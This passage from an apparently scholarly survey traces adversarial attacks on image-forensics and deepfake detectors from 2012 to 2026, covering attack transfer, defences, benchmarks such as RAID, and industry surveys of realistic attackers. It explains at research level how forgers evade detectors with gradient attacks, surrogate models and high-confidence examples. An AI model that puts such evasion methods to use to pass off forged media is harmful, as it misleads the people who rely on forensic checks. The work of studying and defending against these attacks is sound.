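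Even when a forger has perfect knowledge of the detector, a gradient search may produce a set of measurements that the detector accepts but that no picture has. Šrndić and Laskov had run into this problem when they tried to turn computed features into working PDF files. The problem is smaller for histograms, since a forger can usually produce a chosen histogram by changing pixel values. Other attacks avoid it by searching among pictures directly.

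Barni and colleagues warn that surrogate-based attacks may not transfer, because standard learning methods often perform poorly on pictures from a different collection. They expect transfer to be more reliable with deep networks, but the paper they cite for this, by Goodfellow and colleagues, did not test forensic detectors.

### Two kinds of defence

The most common defence was what Barni and colleagues call an adversary-aware detector. The analyst studies a known attack and either builds a second detector for its traces, as Lai and Böhme did for hidden JPEG compression, or retrains the original detector on attacked pictures. Barni and colleagues write the retrained detector as φ(L, X; D ∪ D_A), where D_A is the set of attacked pictures. They point out that this approach assumes the forger will keep attacking the old detector. The forger can study the new one instead, so the exchange of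 attacks and defences may never end.

In 2012, Stamm and two colleagues used game theory to look for an end point in the contest between forgers and forensic analysts. In their example, a forger deletes frames from a video and hides the traces, but the hiding leaves traces too. The forger chooses how thoroughly to hide the deletion, and the analyst sets the thresholds of two detectors, one for each kind of trace. The researchers then calculated the Nash equilibrium, at which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

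The alternative is an intrinsically more secure detector, which should be harder to fool even for an attacker who knows how it works. The analyst can add measurements of how pixels relate to each other, combine several algorithms that look for different traces, or train on the most damaging attack available. Another option is to keep part of the detector secret, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Random feature selection

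Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, the training data and all 686 features, but not which of these features the detector uses. The analyst picks some at random and trains the detector on those alone. This secret meets Carlini and colleagues' first condition, because there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 of the 686 features and the analyst can easily retrain with a new choice if the old one leaks. Chen and colleagues did not test the second condition, resistance to queries, because they assumed the attacker could not send any.

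If an attacker doesn't know the secret set of features a detector uses, the obvious plan is to attack a detector that uses every feature. This spreads the changes over all the features, so only some of the changes affect a detector that uses a few of them. In the toy spam filter example, the easiest way to disguise "click for your free prize" was to disguise "free" and add "meeting". Neither change would affect a filter that happened to use only "prize", "winner" and "click", which would still give the message a score of 4 and block it.

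Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model. If the features are independent and the detector uses only one of them, the attack succeeds about half the time. The defence works better when the features depend on one another, as they do in real pictures. The best direction for an attack on the full set of features is then often a poor direction for an attack on the smaller set the detector uses, and pushing harder does not help much.

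They tested detectors for two kinds of editing: adaptive histogram equalisation, which raises contrast region by region, and median filtering. They used 1,400 photographs for training and 600 for testing. The table shows how often the detectors missed edited pictures when the attacker altered the pixels directly.

| Detector | Contrast editing missed | Median filtering (3 × 3) missed |
|---|---|---|
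| All 686 features, no attack | 0% | 0% |
| All 686 features, under attack | 100% | 100% |
| 20 random features, no attack | 1.3% | 0% |
| 20 random features, under attack | 36% to 55% | 29% to 59% |

The attacks on the full detectors typically needed changes of only about half a step on the 255-step brightness scale, but they took about two hours per picture on an ordinary computer.

Chen and colleagues summarise the benefit as a fall in the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 40%. With 20 features, this is true of the weakest attack, which stops as soon as the full detector's output changes. When attackers altered the pictures further, more than half of the edited pictures evaded detection. Chen and colleagues concede that they would like a lower rate, but suggest that a 40% chance of success may deter a forger who has to be sure of succeeding.

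They also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and how many features it uses. This attacker trains 50 or 100 detectors, each on its own random selection of features, and attacks their average. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector, except on median filtering, where it always did worse. The attack grew stronger with more detectors, so using more than 100 might strengthen it further. The test favoured the attacker by letting them alter the measurements instead of the pixels.

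### Words that mean different things in the two fields

Chen and colleagues describe their results as a tradeoff between security and robustness, where "robustness" means accuracy when nobody is attacking. A deep learning researcher would probably call this a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, using "robustness" for what Chen and colleagues call security. The table lists this difference and three others.

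| Word | Adversarial machine learning | Multimedia forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Aimed at particular inputs or victims (Berkeley), or at a particular wrong label (deep learning) | Aimed at one particular forensic algorithm |
| Universal | Usually describes a single change that fools a model on many different inputs | Effective against many algorithms, including unknown ones for Böhme and Kirchner, or against all that share a feature set for Barni and colleagues |
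| Robustness | Usually resistance to deliberate attacks | Reliability under ordinary processing, noise and natural variation |
| Security | Resistance to attacks, so often close in meaning to "robustness" | Resistance to a deliberate opponent, as distinct from robustness; in Barni's game, measured at the equilibrium |

Nowroozi reproduced the three Berkeley axes while keeping an old meaning of "targeted" in slides for *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting* (2020), a doctoral thesis that Barni and Tondi supervised at Siena. The slides cite Huang and colleagues, but define a targeted attack as one on a specific algorithm and an indiscriminate attack as one on a class of algorithms. An attack that gets any forged picture past one particular detector is therefore targeted under the slides' definition, although it is indiscriminate in the Berkeley scheme.

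### How the terms reached forensics

The borrowing is clearest in the citations. Böhme and Kirchner cited no work on adversarial machine learning in 2012. Barni and colleagues' 2018 overview has 58 references, and at least eight are to such work from outside forensics, including the papers by Huang, Biggio, Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues.

Some researchers also worked across both fields. Fabio Roli, Biggio's co-author on *Wild Patterns*, helped write a 2015 paper on attacking trained forgery detectors with the forensics researcher Luisa Verdoliva and others. *Adversarial Biometric Recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) applied the Cagliari framework to fingerprint and face recognition. It appeared in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, which many forensics researchers would have seen.

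Workshops also brought multimedia forensics and adversarial machine learning together. Barni and Tondi presented their threat models at a multimedia forensics workshop in Bucharest in June 2017. A year later, *Deep Learning in Multimedia Forensics* (Verdoliva, 2018), a talk on the new neural detectors, included an analysis of adversarial attacks. In 2019, WIFS held a special session to connect its community with machine learning researchers. The organisers pointed out in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Special Sessions* that forensics and security researchers could offer decades of experience with strategic attackers in return.

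Much of the work also shared a sponsor in DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which ran a media forensics programme called MediFor. Barni and colleagues' overview and Chen and colleagues' paper both acknowledge the same agreement with DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory. A publication list for a MediFor team, Purdue University's *Journal Papers*, includes work by Barni and Tondi on using neural networks to detect double JPEG compression. The funding probably helped these groups work together, but it did not start the borrowing, because the agreement appears to date from 2016, four years after Barni's keynote.

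### Watermarking and machine learning compared

Some researchers carried ideas in the opposite direction. In March 2017, *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) argued that machine learning and watermarking researchers had unknowingly developed similar attacks and defences. An extended version, *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018), followed the next year. The researchers called their work a first effort to bring the two communities together, although Barni and Pérez-González had included both in their framework in 2013. Quiring and colleagues added a detailed comparison, with experiments.

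They match two attacks on classifiers with two attacks on watermarks. Evading a classifier by querying it corresponds to an oracle attack on a watermark detector, since in both cases the attacker looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary. Model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a classifier from its outputs, corresponds to estimating a secret watermark. Poisoning has no counterpart in watermarking. The assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge does not carry over either, because an attacker who knows the watermark can remove it.

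In one experiment, they trained a neural network to imitate the detector of Broken Arrows, an advanced watermarking scheme. They then used gradients to alter 250 pictures until the network no longer detected a watermark. The real detector found no watermark in any of them either. Quiring and Rieck (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, repeated the attack on 450 pictures and succeeded on all of them, although their imitation was only 75% to 87% accurate. Papernot and colleagues' substitute for the MetaMind classifier had also been useful despite similar inaccuracy.

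The neural attack removed every watermark, but so did a simple median filter. The neural attack preserved more detail than the filter, but it required thousands of pictures marked with the same secret key. Attacks designed by hand for Broken Arrows damaged the pictures even less.

Machine learning could also borrow defences from watermarking. An attacker who searches for a decision boundary sends many queries close to it, and some watermark detectors look for such patterns. Quiring and colleagues showed that the same kind of monitoring could hinder model extraction from decision trees, and they knew of no earlier use of it in machine learning. They also warned that an attacker can get around a randomly shifted decision boundary by estimating a substitute boundary. The Berkeley group had suggested random shifting as a defence in 2006, and watermarking researchers had tried it too.

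### Steganalysis applied to adversarial examples

Schöttle, Schlögl, Böhme and colleagues (2018) borrowed from steganalysis in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that hiding a message in an image and making an adversarial example both involve slightly altering individual pixels, so a method that detects one kind of change might detect the other.

They adapted one of the simplest methods, which predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

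predicted value = ½ × (sum of the four adjacent pixels) − ¼ × (sum of the four diagonal pixels)

The detector averages the differences between actual and predicted values, giving more weight to smooth areas, where prediction is easier. It reports an adversarial example if the average exceeds a threshold. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest average among 50,000 unaltered MNIST digits, and the detector raised no false alarms in their tests.

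They made the adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps like those of the fast gradient sign method while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. They attacked an ordinary network and one retrained on adversarial examples. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the detector caught.

| ε | Made for the ordinary network | Made for the retrained network |
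|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

The retrained network handles small changes well, and the detector easily catches the large changes that fool the network. When Schöttle and colleagues combined the two, the system detected or correctly classified at least 96% of the altered digits at every ε they tried.

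MNIST probably made detection easier than photographs would have, because small changes stand out against the plain black background that fills most of each image. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the network but was not trying to fool the filter. Barni and colleagues raised the same objection to adversary-aware forensic detectors. Schöttle and colleagues thought it would be very hard to defeat both defences with the same image, but they did not test an attacker who tried.

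## Attacks on neural-network forensic detectors, 2017 to 2026

Neural networks made forensic analysis more accurate, but they also had the weakness that Szegedy and colleagues had found in image recognition. In July 2017, David Güera presented an attack on a network that identifies which camera model took a picture. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (Güera, Bestagini and colleagues, 2018) describes the target as a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type for images. The researchers trained it on small patches from 1,611 photographs taken with ten camera models, and it identified the correct camera model for 97.7% of the test patches.

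Güera and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to make a camera-model detector misclassify 91% to 96% of the image patches it had previously classified correctly. A slower attack, designed to make the detector output a chosen camera model, succeeded more than 99% of the time but often left visible marks. The researchers write that their method needs only the detector's predictions, but both attacks use its gradient, which they calculated on the detector itself. The figures therefore describe an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector.

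Francesco Marra and two colleagues also attacked camera identification networks, and tried each attack on networks it was not made for. These transferred attacks succeeded at most 40% of the time, according to *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018).

Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues compared four detectors of image editing in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018). One passes hand-designed measurements to an SVM, and another is a shallow network built to calculate the same measurements. The other two are Xception, which has 42 layers, and a small network by Belhassen Bayar and Matthew Stamm. The attack changed each pixel by one brightness step, the smallest change that survives saving the picture.

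The table shows the share of edited pictures that each detector still caught after an attack prepared on Bayar and Stamm's network. Before the attack, every detector caught at least 88% of each kind of edited picture.

| Editing | Bayar and Stamm's network | SVM | Shallow network | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blurring | 0% | 1% | 8% | 12% |
| Light JPEG compression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
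| Enlargement by 1% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Median filtering, 3 × 3 | 0% | 87% | 45% | 10% |
| Median filtering, 7 × 7 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 27% |

The attack hid blurring, compression and resizing from all four detectors, but the SVM and the shallow network still caught much of the median filtering. Gragnaniello and colleagues suggest that, at least for median filtering, the added noise exploits weaknesses of one detector without restoring the properties of an unedited picture. They report no test with random noise of the same size, so some of the other detectors' errors may have been ones that any noise of that size would cause.

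They had more success hiding median filtering with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce pictures that another cannot tell from genuine ones. After their best GAN had repaired the filtered pictures, every detector caught fewer than half of them.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Barni and colleagues studied transfer more systematically. In their terms, the attacker prepares the attack on a source network, and the analyst uses a target network. The two can differ in training data, in design (cross-model mismatch), or in both.

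The training data were about 2,000 uncompressed photographs from the RAISE collection and the same number of high-quality JPEG pictures from VISION, a collection taken with phones and tablets. The two designs were Bayar and Stamm's network, with three convolutional layers, and a deeper network with nine. Each network learned to detect either median filtering or a reduction to 80% of the original size. Without an attack, their accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.5%.

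Barni and colleagues used two attack methods at two strengths each, which gave 32 combinations of attack, task and mismatch. The attacks fooled the source network at least 98% of the time. They fooled the target network more than half the time in only six of the 32 combinations, and at most 18% of the time in the rest. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples in image forensics generally do not transfer, and that analysts could make attacks harder by denying the attacker full knowledge of the detector.

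Five of the six successful transfers came from the stronger version of the iterative fast gradient sign method. The table shows how often it fooled the target network.

| Source network | Target network | Resizing | Median filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, RAISE | Small, VISION | 69.2% | 84.5% |
| Small, VISION | Small, RAISE | 0.2% | 94.2% |
| Small, RAISE | Deeper, RAISE | 0.2% | 82.5% |
| Small, VISION | Deeper, RAISE | 0.4% | 79.6% |

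This attack hid median filtering from the target network in all four settings, so the 82.5% result looks like part of a pattern, although Barni and colleagues describe it as the only exception in the cross-model tests. The attack changed pixels by about 2.5 brightness steps on average, which left visible artefacts in smooth areas. When the changes were about a tenth of that size, it hid median filtering at most 18% of the time.

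The results also conflict with those of Gragnaniello and colleagues, who found that median filtering was the hardest edit to hide from other detectors and that resizing was much easier to hide. The two groups used different filter sizes, detectors and attack strengths, so neither result shows that one kind of editing is easier to hide in general. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) nevertheless states that Barni and colleagues proved that attacks on these detectors do not transfer.

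### Attacks with higher confidence

Barni and Tondi soon qualified their own result in work with two researchers in Beijing. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* that popular attack software looks for the smallest change that fools the source network, and that this change may be too small to cross the target network's slightly different decision boundary.

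A network calculates a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest. Li and colleagues continue the attack until

z(unedited) − z(edited) > c

where z is the source network's score for each class and c is the confidence that the attacker demands. With c = 0, the attack stops as soon as the source network makes a mistake.

The table shows how often attacks prepared on VGG-16, a network designed for general image recognition, fooled Bayar and Stamm's network. Li and colleagues trained both networks on RAISE. The ranges cover four attack methods, and the last column converts the reported picture quality into a typical change per pixel.

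| Editing to hide | Success with c = 0 | Success with the highest c | Typical change with the highest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filtering | 5.4% to 27.2% | 91.2% to 96.6% | 1 to 2 brightness steps |
| Resizing | 0.4% to 1.8% | 51.6% to 64.4% | 6 to 9 brightness steps |
| Added random noise | 1.2% to 10.8% | 79.9% to 92.2% | about 1 brightness step |

Between other pairs of networks, attacks succeeded up to 97.4% of the time for median filtering, 85.2% for resizing and 95.4% for added noise. Attacks on resizing detectors still transferred poorly in some cases, succeeding only about 20% of the time from the deeper network to Bayar and Stamm's and at most 40% when both the design and the training data differed. Raising the attack's confidence occasionally reduced its success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the picture then moves so far that it crosses the target's boundary twice and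 is classified correctly again.

The earlier attacks therefore failed to transfer largely because they were weak. Weak attacks were also the main reason neural networks appeared robust in Biggio and colleagues' 2013 tests.

### Why transfer may differ in forensics

Barni and colleagues could not say why forensic networks seemed less vulnerable to transferred attacks than ordinary image-recognition networks. One plausible reason is that two networks that recognise dogs must both rely on roughly what dogs look like, whereas forensic networks can use any of several faint traces. Two equally accurate forensic networks may therefore rely on different traces, so an attack that removes the trace used by one leaves the trace used by the other.

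The results for resizing fit this explanation. The attack worked 69.2% of the time from RAISE to VISION but only 0.2% of the time in the other direction. Barni and colleagues suspect that the networks had partly learned quirks of their training images. They also suggest that median filtering is so easy to detect that different networks learn similar features for it, which would help attacks transfer.

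If attacks rarely transfer between networks, the white-box assumption makes a secret detector look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues' results weaken this objection to the assumption, because their attacker usually succeeded without access to the target network. Secrecy still forced the attacker to alter the pictures more and gave the resizing detectors some protection. But the amount of protection depends on the attacker's choice of surrogate, which the defender cannot control.

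### Detectors of AI-generated images

By 2020, forensic researchers were also trying to recognise pictures that a neural network had generated from scratch. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a leading detector by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues. Wang's group had trained it on pictures from one generator, ProGAN, yet it also recognised pictures from ten others, even after blurring or JPEG compression.

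Carlini and Farid measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank fakes as more genuine than real pictures.

The detector's AUC was about 0.97 before the attacks. An attacker with full access to the detector could reduce this to 0.0005 by changing pixels by at most one brightness step. Changing 1% of the pixels this way made the detector classify half of the fakes as real. A single visible patch that covered 1% of the picture and could be added to any fake reduced the AUC to 0.085.

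For a black-box test, Carlini and Farid trained their own, simpler detector and attacked that. Its AUC was only 0.85, but the attacks transferred to Wang's detector and reduced that detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. Carlini and Farid assumed that the attacker knows the general type of detector in use, and they trained their own detector on ProGAN pictures, as Wang's group had done. Because the attacker has this knowledge, Biggio and Roli would call the attack gray-box rather than black-box.

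Wang's detector was much more fragile than an ordinary image-recognition network of the same design, which needed changes more than 16 times as large before its accuracy fell to chance. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the detector, they found a regular pattern aligned with the blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the detector had learned an incidental feature of how its training pictures were compressed.

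### The RAID dataset

Biggio's group at Cagliari and several partners later produced *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a standard test for such detectors. They started with 4,800 real pictures and 19,200 from four text-to-image generators. They altered each one to fool seven detectors at once, reasoning that a change that fools all seven will probably fool others. The current version contains 216,000 altered pictures, made with three attack methods and three limits on the change to any pixel.

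The researchers list what the attacker can access and which surrogates they use in each experiment. When the attacker knew the detector and could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255, the AUC fell to 0.05 or less for all seven detectors. Attacks prepared on a single detector transferred mainly to detectors of a similar design. Three of the seven build on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and attacks prepared on these barely affected two of the conventional CNNs. An attack prepared on six detectors together transferred better, reducing the AUC of the seventh to between 0.02 and 0.36.

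Eddoubi and colleagues then tested detectors they had not used to make the dataset. The table shows the results, under the same limit of 16 steps, for the five detectors that other groups had trained.

| Detector | AUC on unaltered pictures | AUC on RAID |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |

In a small test with 50 generated pictures, the share recognised fell from 66% to 0% for the commercial detector Sightengine and from 60% to 44% for another, HIVE.

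RAID also alters real pictures to make them look fake, which lowers the AUC more than a forger who alters only fakes would. Eddoubi and colleagues do not call the changes imperceptible, and at 16 steps the pictures differ measurably from the originals. Random noise with the same limit did far less damage than the attack. JPEG compression after the attack partly restored the performance of the CLIP-based detectors, so a website that recompresses uploads may weaken such attacks.

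Eddoubi and colleagues present RAID as a test that can show that a detector is not robust but cannot prove that it is, because a detector that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed for it.

Research on attacks has not kept up with the number of new detectors, according to *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026). The paper finds that adversarial examples also fool detectors that need no training and instead measure how accurately an image generator can reproduce a picture.

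### Sixty deepfake detectors

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered picture or video of a person. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors that differed only in network design, training data and pretraining (the general training a network receives before it learns the forensic task). They used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fakes to fool each detector, then tested the altered fakes on the other 59. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

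Both methods succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector used to prepare the attack. Against other detectors, the first method succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and the second 19.5%. The first method's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when the target had the same network design as the detector used to prepare the attack. The second method benefited most from shared pretraining, which added 21 points, and shared training data, which added 19. Many developers start from the same publicly available pretrained networks, so an attacker may be able to download the one a secret detector was built from.

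These averages are similar to the low figures that Barni and colleagues reported, but they don't show how much an attacker gains from having many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues also found that at least one altered version of a fake fooled the target 96.4% of the time. The rate was still 64.5% after excluding surrogates that shared the target's network design or were trained on all of its training data.

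An attacker with a single attempt would do worse than these figures, because they can't know in advance which version will work, but one who can test versions on the detector could come closer. The detectors were also fairly weak before the attack, with an average AUC of 0.75 on a mixture of fakes. Even so, the results show that a low success rate with one surrogate, or averaged over many, is poor evidence that a secret detector is safe.

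### Defences

Barni, Ehsan Nowroozi and Tondi, at Siena, tried to make detectors harder to attack even for someone with perfect knowledge of them. They adapted the one-and-a-half-class classifier, which Biggio and colleagues had proposed in 2015. An ordinary classifier divides all pictures between two classes, so a picture unlike anything in the training data may still count as authentic. The one-and-a-half-class design adds classifiers that each learn what one class looks like and reject everything else. It made attacks harder in tests on three kinds of editing, with little loss of accuracy on unattacked pictures. However, the detector used SVMs and hand-designed measurements, so the tests do not show how well the idea works for a neural network.

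The same researchers and a colleague also extended Chen and colleagues' random feature selection to neural networks. They trained new classifiers on a secret random subset of the features a network had extracted. This made attacks on the original network less likely to transfer, although in some cases simply retraining the detector worked as well. Li and colleagues proposed testing randomised defences against their high-confidence attacks, which are designed to survive small shifts in the decision boundary.

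The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked pictures. Carlini and Farid doubted that it would be enough on its own, because it gives only limited robustness even in ordinary image recognition. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested it on five deepfake detectors in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They trained the detectors on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested them on pictures from that dataset and another, Celeb-DF. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that the detectors got wrong, averaged over three attack methods.

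| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |

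"Same design" and "different design" refer to the network the attacker used to prepare the attack. Adversarial training helped greatly on FaceForensics++, especially when the attacked pictures came from several surrogates, and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. On Celeb-DF it helped little, and training with the fast gradient sign method made the detectors worse.

The detectors made more mistakes on Celeb-DF even without an attack, and the table counts every wrong answer, so the Celeb-DF figures include errors that the attacks did not cause. Serrano and colleagues prepared all the attacks on networks trained on FaceForensics++, the dataset also used to train the detectors. Their claim that an attacker does not need the same kind of data as the defender therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested.

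### Threat models in the newest tests

Tests published in 2026 still use "robustness" in different senses. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) uses the word in the older forensic sense. It describes a competition in which detectors had to handle 36 kinds of transformation that images may undergo after they are created.

*Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) proposes a new detector and states its threat model. The attacker wants a generated picture to pass as real without losing its quality or meaning, knows the common detector designs, and can train surrogates. The attacker may also run the picture through another image generator to remove its traces. The paper claims robustness only to the attacks and ordinary degradations it tested, much as Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019.

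An attacker may not need gradients or a surrogate. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) turns advice that people share online into 156 image-processing tools, without using any feedback from the detectors. Each of six leading detectors was vulnerable to at least one tool, and for every detector the most effective tool also beat the strongest of six existing attacks. As with Mamede and colleagues' 96.4%, this comparison favours the attacker because the best tool was chosen after testing, whereas a real attacker would have to find out which one works.

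## Disputes over which attackers are realistic, 2018 to 2026

Research on adversarial examples usually assumes an attacker who receives an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who this attacker might be in practice. They found the same assumption in more than fifty papers that proposed defences. Such papers presented small changes as a security threat, but they seldom mentioned a real system and almost never discussed one at length.

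### The rules of the game

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Disguising a face to fool a camera while guards watch |
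| Any input that carries a certain content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the first kind of change and could not find one. A less noticeable attack often has some advantage, such as working longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will use a visible one. People watching a pirated boxing match put up with a cropped picture, or one filmed from a television screen.

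Papers often justified their defences with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs over.

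Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. The researchers also tested a defence for MNIST digits that nobody had broken within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and the network made a mistake after a median of six tries. Such lines fall outside the defence's threat model, so the result does not refute its designers' claim, but it shows how narrow that claim is.

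Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method, set out a different view in the same paper. He argued that the number of errors in a model usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. How much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up then depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

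Gilmer and colleagues exempt from this criticism some of the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, where real attackers existed and researchers had reasons for the limits they set on the attacker.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. Only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent e-mails and ordinary malware than about adversarial machine learning, which the analyst said "looks futuristic".

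Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer, Battista Biggio and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on a machine learning system. Of the other 19, nine gave too little detail, six described data breaches and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using company computers to mine cryptocurrency.

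Even the five cases are uncertain. Two concerned recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the most detailed case, a poisoning attack that required no mathematics, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The Berkeley group would call this a causative attack.

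*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, of 271 practitioners, on what outsiders could access. A white-box evasion attack requires access to both the model and its inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. If access to the model is not required, the figure rises to 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues describe the 4.1% as vulnerable, but the survey covered only access, so some of these models might withstand an attack.

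The table compares the number of test queries that respondents allowed outsiders to send with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | not applicable |
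| No answer | 19.1% | not applicable |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query counts that is rare in practice. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where queries are unlimited, so the mismatch matters less than it may seem. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries.

Research on poisoning also tended to assume more access than attackers were likely to have. Thirteen of 16 papers assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and 30.3% used no public data. However, the Berkeley group's dictionary attack on SpamBayes had worked by poisoning only 1% of the training data.

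Both surveys recruited people through personal contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for industry as a whole. Respondents could report only attacks they had noticed.

### Attackers who guess

In July 2022, Kathrin Grosse presented survey results at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, where some participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". The discussion led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), a paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies, including Meta. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples.

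They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In one month, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

This sample would miss some sophisticated attacks because it contains pages near the detector's decision boundary. The attacker in Biggio and colleagues' model tries to make the classifier confidently wrong, and a page that succeeded would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim to have proved their title. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

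They also described Facebook's spam detection system, which surrounds its learned models with several layers of checks. The first layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries, and the system delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which message caused a block. An attack that fools one model in a laboratory might not get through such a system.

Their third case was a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. The winners were the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries therefore leaves out much of what an attack requires, especially people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences.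 Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Later work broadly supports them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder ever using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

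### The case for worst-case tests

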